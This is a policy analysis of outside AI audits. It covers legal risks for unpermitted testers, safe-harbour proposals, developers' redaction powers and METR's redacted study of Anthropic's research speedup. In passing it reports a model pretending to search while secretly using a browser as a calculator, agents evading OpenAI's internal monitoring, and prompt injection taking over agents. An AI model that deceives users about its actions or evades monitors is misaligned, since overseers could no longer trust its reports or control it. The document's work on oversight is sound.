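Brundage and colleagues put regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, their highest level of assurance, along with short-notice site visits and staff interviews. This makes sense for inspections meant to catch a determined, well-funded deceiver, who may be hiding computing hardware. Unannounced checks through ordinary accounts are much simpler. An audit at the lowest level could include them now, and would gain the most from them because it relies so heavily on the company's word.

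Surprise can also help with evidence that never leaves the company. Apollo agreed with OpenAI on the models and periods it would examine, so the company knew where Apollo would look. If an evaluator chose weeks and training runs at random after they had ended, the developer could not know in advance which records to prepare. Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of logs for the highest assurance levels, but it needs no special technology, only a developer willing to open whichever records are selected.

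A model can still recognise an artificial prompt. Williams and colleagues reduced that problem by taking real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated exchanges as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The method underestimated one misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, which used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast rate was about a twentieth of the eventual one.

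Developers hold the conversations best suited to this purpose, so outside evaluators would need access to them or a substitute. The researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent private data. That is good enough for a rough outside check on chatbots, though the researchers did not test whether it would work for agents. Replaying conversations is a weak way to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

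## Legal risks of testing without the developer's permission

An evaluator who tests a product unannounced usually uses an ordinary account, which requires accepting the developer's terms of service. Those terms often forbid the prompts that a safety test needs. A developer that objects can close the account without going to court. It can also sue for breach of contract or under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections.

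### What the terms forbid

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rules of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The rules generally banned jailbreaks, other ways around a model's safeguards, and requests for many kinds of harmful content. The companies wrote these bans to stop misuse but didn't make clear when a researcher could break them in good faith. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, although OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

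In one case, an artist tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Testers who lose accounts this way get no refund, so the cost can soon reach hundreds of dollars. The company may also block their credit card and email address.

The threat also affects research that never leads to a ban. Longpre and colleagues found that uncertainty led researchers to run milder tests, such as testing text rather than images, and led some to share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already test AI models, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred from testing altogether. The real effect could therefore be larger.

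A developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would probably struggle to show much loss from a few thousand prompts that the tester had paid for.

### Whether breaking the terms is hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also lets the computer's owner sue, usually only after losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The question for an evaluator is whether breaking the terms of service makes their access unauthorised.

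The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the legal risk of testing websites without permission in *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in 2020. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fictitious job-seekers and jobs on hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then compare how the sites ranked the candidates to find out whether they discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers asked the court to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech.

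Judge John Bates decided that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act, so he did not rule on that question. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning of what might be criminal. Treating a breach as a crime also "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction", he wrote. He noted that a breach could still have consequences under civil law. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) adds that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

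The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) does bind them. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA Exceeds Authorized Access Issue* (2021) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, and that an improper motive is not enough. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett calling this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry".

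An evaluator who asks a chatbot a forbidden question is in much the same position as Van Buren, because the developer has let them use the chatbot and they have used it for a purpose the developer prohibits. They face more legal risk if a prompt gives them access to something the developer has not let them use, such as another customer's conversations or a tool meant for its staff.

A jailbreak that only gets a harmful answer out of the model is harder to classify. It doesn't open a closed part of the computer, which favours the tester, but a developer could argue that its filter is a gate. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not say how somebody must get past a gate to break the law, or whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts do too.

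Returning after a ban is probably the riskiest step. Judge Bates left open whether a cease-and-desist letter withdraws permission to use a public website. But the federal appeals court that covers California had already ruled, in Facebook v. Power Ventures, that people can break the act by continuing after the owner has explicitly revoked permission. Evaluators who open a second account under another name after a ban therefore take a much bigger legal risk than they did with the first.

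Criminal prosecution is a smaller risk, because the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, thinks the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

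### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. An AI product is partly copyrighted software behind a login, so a tester who gets around the login or a filter could face a claim under it.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or with permission from the owner or operator of the computer system. It works well for someone who buys a voting machine and takes it apart. A closed AI model runs on the developer's servers, so an evaluator would need the developer's permission to qualify.

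In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, including whether it produces biased or sexually explicit material or infringes copyright. Opponents called the request too broad and premature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption that would not require the system owner's permission. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the proposed research, but that some prompts might violate it and that fear of the law was holding researchers back.

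The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Office argued that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

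The Office was largely right about the practical danger, since an exemption from copyright law would not reopen a closed account. But it gave researchers no assurance that their prompts fall outside section 1201, and its decision stands until the next set of exemptions, due in October 2027.

### How Facebook ended an audit without suing

Facebook showed how much a company can do through its control of accounts. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University, which studied political advertising on the platform. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. The researchers could then check Facebook's public archive of political ads against what people saw, including how advertisers had targeted them.

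In October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. They continued the project, and in August 2021 Facebook closed the personal accounts, pages and apps connected with it. This also cut the team off from Facebook's own research tools, which the researchers had been using for other work, including on vaccine misinformation.

Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that the company was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research. The privacy concern deserved an answer, but Facebook never had to argue it before a judge. If it had sued, the researchers could have defended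 themselves in court and perhaps kept working in the meantime.

AI developers have even more control over what researchers can see than Facebook did. Longpre and colleagues note that advanced models usually require an account and that their answers aren't public, as many social media posts are. Volunteers on Facebook could at least copy what already appeared on their screens. An evaluator without an account can't study a closed model unless somebody else sends the prompts.

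### A safe harbour in two parts

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue, would treat the testing as authorised under the anti-hacking law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

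The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. The developer would offer a research access programme with independent review of applications, and an open appeals process for suspended accounts. The developer would also reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised, and would not restrict research because the findings might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

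A developer can't waive criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even as a test, and Longpre and colleagues think only governments can protect researchers from prosecution for doing so.

### Could attackers claim the protection?

Someone planning a cyberattack could call themselves a researcher, and a developer who reviews a flagged account can see the suspicious prompt but not the reason for it.

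The objection is weak when applied to the legal safe harbour. A court or reviewer would look afterwards at what the person did, and an attacker who used or sold a flaw instead of reporting it would not qualify. The terms of service are also unlikely to be the main deterrent for someone who intends to commit a crime.

The technical safe harbour is riskier because it may keep a dangerous account open. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their work in advance, giving their names, institutions, account keys, topics and timetable. The company could suspend a flagged account as usual if it was unregistered. If it was registered, the company would check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts match the plan, and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an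 independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

These checks would stop most impostors, but they have drawbacks. The first criterion would exclude people without an institution, such as an independent artist like the one Midjourney suspended. Registration would also tell the developer which accounts belong to testers, which defeats the purpose of an unannounced test. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers instead, but their proposal would trace each organisation's use through its own account keys, so the developer could still recognise the traffic. Keeping the list of testers' accounts only with the outside organisation, as in agreed but unannounced checks, would avoid this.

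Review after the fact also can't undo the harm if a model has already given an impostor useful instructions for making a weapon. A developer could reasonably turn off its strictest biological filters only for vetted testers, not for every registered researcher. For tests of bias, deception or bad medical advice, the danger is much smaller, so the objection is weak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between wider research and misuse needs more empirical study.

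### Who has adopted either part

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour for security researchers in January 2024 to cover "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith.

In its rules on HackerOne, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether researchers acted in good faith, though it says it will generally presume so if they follow the rules. Jailbreaks and harmful answers are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to email it about them. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a model's behaviour therefore knows where to report it, but has no clear promise about how Anthropic will treat their testing.

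Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is not independent evidence of what they did afterwards.

Since then, developers have mostly offered rewards. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws, such as those that let hidden text take over another user's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time, and jailbreaks are out of scope. This threshold is sensible for deciding what to pay for, but it excludes rare failures. OpenAI's announcement does not promise legal protection or protection from bans.

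OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in biology, but only from testers they have chosen. Participants in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful questions. The program covers only one of Anthropic's safeguards.

HackerOne has turned the legal part of the proposal into a standard text, *Safe Harbor*, that its customers can adopt. Adopters promise not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some of the terms of service, and to support them if a third party sues. The company may not be the only judge of good faith or withdraw the protection afterwards, which makes the text stronger than Anthropic's clause. Companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older protection for security research is on by default for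 new programmes. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the text in January.

The text also covers only the adopter's own systems. If a bank adopts it, an evaluator can test the bank's chatbot without fear of legal action from the bank, but the developer of the underlying model has made no such promise. A jailbreak that works on one company's model also often works on others, so an outsider who finds a shared flaw has to report it to several companies and needs protection from each of them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others that HackerOne lists among its influences, calls for a more robust system for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

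The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the broadest promise. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, and not to retaliate against them by legal or technical means, such as lawsuits or account bans. This protection applies only to evaluators whose applications the company has accepted, and they must, among other things, respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure procedure.

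| Arrangement | Whom it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safe harbour, as extended in 2024 | Security researchers and academic safety researchers | Unclear which tests count |
| Anthropic's disclosure rules | Security researchers | Anthropic judges good faith; jailbreaks are out of scope |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith testers of a company that adopts it | Covers only that company's systems |
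| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the signatory has accepted | No protection for uninvited testers |

### When a company has to show something

The EU goes further for researchers who study large online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them request data from the same platforms that must pay for yearly audits. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public on a platform. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply for internal data, such as records of how a platform recommends posts, to study risks to society.

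A national regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. When it asks for a change, it must propose an alternative.

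A platform that refuses can face a fine. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. This law would have put Edelson and McCoy in a much stronger position, although their volunteers' data would still have raised privacy questions.

These rules apply to platforms and search engines, so they don't entitle researchers to study an AI developer's internal-only models or training records. They also cover fewer people than a safe harbour could, since an amateur who finds a flaw by accident is unlikely to qualify as a vetted researcher.

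A safe harbour would not give outsiders access to a developer's records either. If OpenAI had adopted both parts in full before July 2026, outsiders could have sent its public models any prompt the policy allowed, but they would not have seen the agents' message board. OpenAI could also have declined to answer the outsiders' questions about their findings or to fix the problems they found.

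## Trade secrets, redactions and control over the report

An auditor who has seen a developer's records still has to publish something, and the contract that let the auditor in usually gives the developer some power over the result. A developer may hold any of four powers over a report:

- to read it before publication;
- to comment on it, leaving the auditor to decide what to change;
- to have information removed, which is a redaction right;
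- to forbid publication.

The mildest power a developer can have over a report is to read it before publication. There is a good reason to allow this, since the developer may need to fix a security hole before attackers can read about it. The company also gains time to prepare its reply to journalists. Comments can improve a report, and in its spring pilot with four companies, METR made minor edits for accuracy after the participants had commented. A developer with a veto can block publication entirely, and the public may never learn that the report exists.

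In practice, the powers to comment, redact and veto are hard to tell apart. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, one contract between a developer and an evaluator can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential until somebody publishes it, so a clause written as a redaction right could work as a veto. OpenAI may also "request" redactions from both Apollo Research and Transluce. If the evaluator can refuse, OpenAI has only a power to comment. Transluce evidently can't refuse freely, because it lists redactions among the restrictions on its editorial control.

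### Where each agreement stands

| Agreement | What the developer can remove or forbid | What the evaluator can say about removals |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Anything, because Anthropic must approve publication | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | Some information, but no veto | Similar rights to METR's in the third tier |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged material and some details of model architecture | The nature of each removal, and whether METR thinks it justified |
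| METR's study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
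| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information; the public gets only a broad summary | Could not independently disclose removals |

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. A newcomer may well misread a result, so it makes sense for the company to comment on the draft. But that risk is a poor reason for a veto, because the company can publish its own reply if it thinks a reviewer has made a mistake.

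METR's terms in the third tier are the best for readers. UA.News reports that METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A company that redacts too much therefore risks public criticism from the evaluator it invited.

Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, forbids OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. That protection is useful but hard to enforce, because most of the damaging evidence about a company's models is also confidential. OpenAI could therefore cite confidentiality to remove the evidence behind an unfavourable finding. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

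Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, so its public report will cover only released models. This is a more serious limit than the redaction right. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on released models but failed on the internal one, the public would see only the results for released models and might reasonably conclude that the tests were sound. Transluce can say that restrictions affected its conclusions, which would at least hint at a problem.

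### The October negotiations

These terms are better than the ones developers had wanted a few weeks earlier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

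Both companies disputed the account, though neither denied all of it. Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control was not accurate for "all" of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

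OpenAI had not followed that practice in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the results, while the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two nonprofits said that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose redactions. They expected more openness in future. OpenAI may have changed its approach between the summer and October, as Apollo's and Transluce's terms suggest. But an outsider who read its reply to Reuters would have assumed that evaluators could already disclose redactions independently.

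### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the first large report that shows what a broad redaction right does in practice. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help to build better models could produce them faster than anyone can check them.

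METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, figures for headcount and computing power, internal surveys, and counts of the code that staff and AI agents had written. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. In a few cases Anthropic declined to provide information it thought too sensitive. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

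Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and wrote that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. If AI were responsible for only half, that figure would be 1.5, and there would be much less reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself.

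METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The published version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

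### What a reader can still check

The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

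Someone with only the public evidence could accept that Anthropic has sped up and still think the figure of two is too high. The 80% figure is harder to check. The remaining public evidence for it includes informal Slack polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a person can write code 12 times faster and still have to wait a week for a training run.

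Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and the team did not reach its main conclusion unanimously. A second group of experts should look at evidence this ambiguous. The need for a second reading would be much smaller if the redacted pages held one decisive graph.

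Even so, METR's access gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. That is below 2, but most readers would take Anthropic's phrase to mean a much lower figure.

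ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published both criticisms even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

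### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details were confidential and might help its rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote on X that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff.

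The safety half of this argument is serious. If a training method halves the computing power needed for a given result, describing it would help every developer, including careless ones. But the argument justifies some redactions better than others. A rival can copy a method after reading how it works, but if it reads only that bottlenecks look unlikely for a year, it learns where to invest, which is useful but much less valuable. METR was able to publish that conclusion about bottlenecks without the analysis behind it.

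Anthropic's commercial interest favours the same redactions as its safety argument, so outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and its secrets were part of its value. McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions doesn't settle which motive applied. Most of METR's data came from Anthropic, so the agreement is not an independent check.

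METR itself complained only mildly, writing on X that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Investors similarly rely on a company auditor's judgement, but METR had to devise much of its own method for measuring acceleration, and another competent team might have chosen a different one.

McCandlish said that this study is separate from the embedded evaluations that Anthropic promised in September and began before them. METR's newer terms should therefore make the next report more informative. Estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts do not obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture, the three areas CNA lists for permitted redactions. However, CNA introduces that list with "such as", and Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. If METR's first report as an embedded evaluator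 has similar gaps, the permitted redactions are broader than those three areas suggest.

### Changes that no contract requires

The report on the Hugging Face attack lost less evidence to redaction. OpenAI removed non-public information, but METR and Redwood said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from changes they made to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

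None of the four powers covers this kind of influence. OpenAI didn't have to remove a harsh sentence if the investigators had already decided not to write it. The influence is also hard to measure, because readers can't see what the investigators would have written without it. METR had described something similar in its spring pilot, where it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In November it again warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

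Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators "know that it comes at a cost". Still, METR keeps publishing unwelcome findings. In May it called the evidence in a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate, and Anthropic gave it wider access afterwards. The fear seems to affect tone and emphasis more than verdicts. But a report conveys its investigators' alarm through tone, and a reader would want to know how alarmed the investigators of the Hugging Face attack really were.

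### When secrecy protects the public

Some details should stay out of any public report, whoever wrote it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, recommends openness by default and lists three things to withhold:

- test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon;
- methods for getting around a model's safeguards;
- enough of any test set to keep it out of the training data of future models, which would otherwise learn the answers.

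ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples, instead of publishing it. SecureBio could probably report on biological weapons this way without including any recipes. Evaluators should still publish which model version they tested, the settings and method they used, how uncertain the results are, and what ties they have to the developer.

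Redacting even a small detail can make a result hard to interpret. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A model that scores 87% might not be any better. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 81% to 85%, and the same four-point gap would probably be real. If a developer removed the number of questions as a trade secret, readers would still see the score but couldn't tell these two cases apart.

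All three items on ISED's list concern misuse or the validity of future tests, and the evaluator has its own reason to withhold each one. The list does not include commercial secrets. Anthropic's roadmap argument would extend the same reasoning from criminals to competitors, which is a large extension because almost any fact about how a developer works could help some competitor.

### Saying what was removed

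The easiest remedy is to let the auditor describe what was redacted. METR has done this at different levels of detail. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected the conclusions. The Anthropic report lists its redactions in a table, and they affected most of the best evidence.

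A reader who knew only that each report contained redactions would have treated the two alike. A good disclosure therefore covers what kind of material was removed, whether any conclusion depends on it, and whether the auditor thought the removal was justified. Of the agreements above, only METR's newer terms with Anthropic clearly allow the auditor to disclose that opinion.

But disclosure tells readers how much they must take on trust without giving them the evidence. It has also done the developer little harm so far. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence knowing that METR would announce this, and it had its defence ready the same day.

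### Showing the full report to somebody else

Another remedy is to give the unredacted version to a reader who can keep it secret. ISED recommends something similar, in which the public gets the least detail, trusted bodies such as governments get more, and the developer that has to fix the problem gets the full findings.

Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will see the results on internal-only models, and can compare the complete findings with the published version and ask executives why they wanted a passage removed. That should discourage the redactions that would be most embarrassing to explain. But if the committee agrees with the executives, this doesn't help the public much, because the published terms don't require the committee to tell anyone else what it read.

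Review by an outside body would be a better test of the redactions. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December, repeating that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

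Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something is not a reason for refusing to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His logic is right, because the roadmap argument is about what rivals would learn, and a committee of MPs is not a rival. Anthropic could still answer that politicians leak and that each extra copy adds risk. It could reduce that risk by letting a few members or specialist advisers read the report on its own premises.

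MPs may also not be the best people to read a hundred-page report on algorithmic efficiency. Britain's AI Security Institute would understand the report better but can't demand to see it. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the same committee's proposal for a separate regulator, which could require independent verification of safety claims and halt risky training. Such a regulator could read an unredacted audit and act on it. It could also rule on disputed redactions, which no body does now. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

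Compulsory disclosure to a regulator might make developers more careful about what they show auditors. Anthropic gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything, and it might have shown less if it had known that a government would read the result. A company can't hold back in this way if the law also sets what the auditor may see, so disclosure and access requirements work best together.

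### Deadlines

A developer that can't veto a report can still delay it. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August, and the summary came out ten weeks later, on 22 October. They had found ways for agents to evade the monitoring, so OpenAI had good reason to want time for repairs. By publication, OpenAI had told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

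Delay matters more if METR is right about the pace of progress. Its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models from 15 July and appeared sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. At twice the old speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. Brinsa argues that when models help to build their successors, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

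A contract could give the developer a fixed period to request redactions, perhaps two weeks, and let the auditor publish once it expires. If the auditor had to wait for an answer, the developer could hold up publication by not replying. Security flaws would need longer, and the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues describe for outside researchers would be a sensible limit.

Deadlines don't limit how much a company removes, and a short one could lead it to remove more, because a lawyer with two days to review a hundred pages will black out anything doubtful. METR's report on Anthropic came out a week after the work ended. To prevent hasty cuts, the contract could require a written reason for each redaction and let the auditor restore the material once the reason no longer applies, such as when a competitor publishes the same method or Anthropic describes it in a system card.

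## What makes an auditor impartial

An auditor is impartial if its verdict depends only on the evidence. If an auditor were given the same logs and test results twice, once with Anthropic's name on them and once with a rival's, and reached different verdicts, it would be biased. This test is hard to run on a real audit, so rules for auditors usually concern independence instead. An independent auditor has no ties that give it a reason to prefer one verdict.

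Independence makes an evaluator more likely to be impartial but doesn't guarantee it. An evaluator whose sister works at OpenAI may still judge the company fairly, and one with no ties to anybody may have decided before seeing any evidence. An evaluator who is fair but unskilled will miss some dangers and raise some false alarms, so their mistakes should go in both directions. A biased evaluator's mistakes go mostly in one direction, which an outsider can detect by checking enough of them.

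### How evaluators depend on developers

An evaluator may depend on a developer for payment, for being chosen, for other business, for the value of shares, for a future job, or for continued access to the models.

METR accepts no fees for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models, which is the closest thing it has to a payment. METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering, so if a developer cut it off, it would lose a research tool as well as a company to study. METR has disclosed that this free use, along with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported.

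Accenture has a much stronger tie, because Anthropic is paying for Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to evaluate its models. Accenture and Anthropic also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic deserves credit for saying so. Companies normally pay their own financial auditors too, and most of those auditors are presumably honest most of the time.

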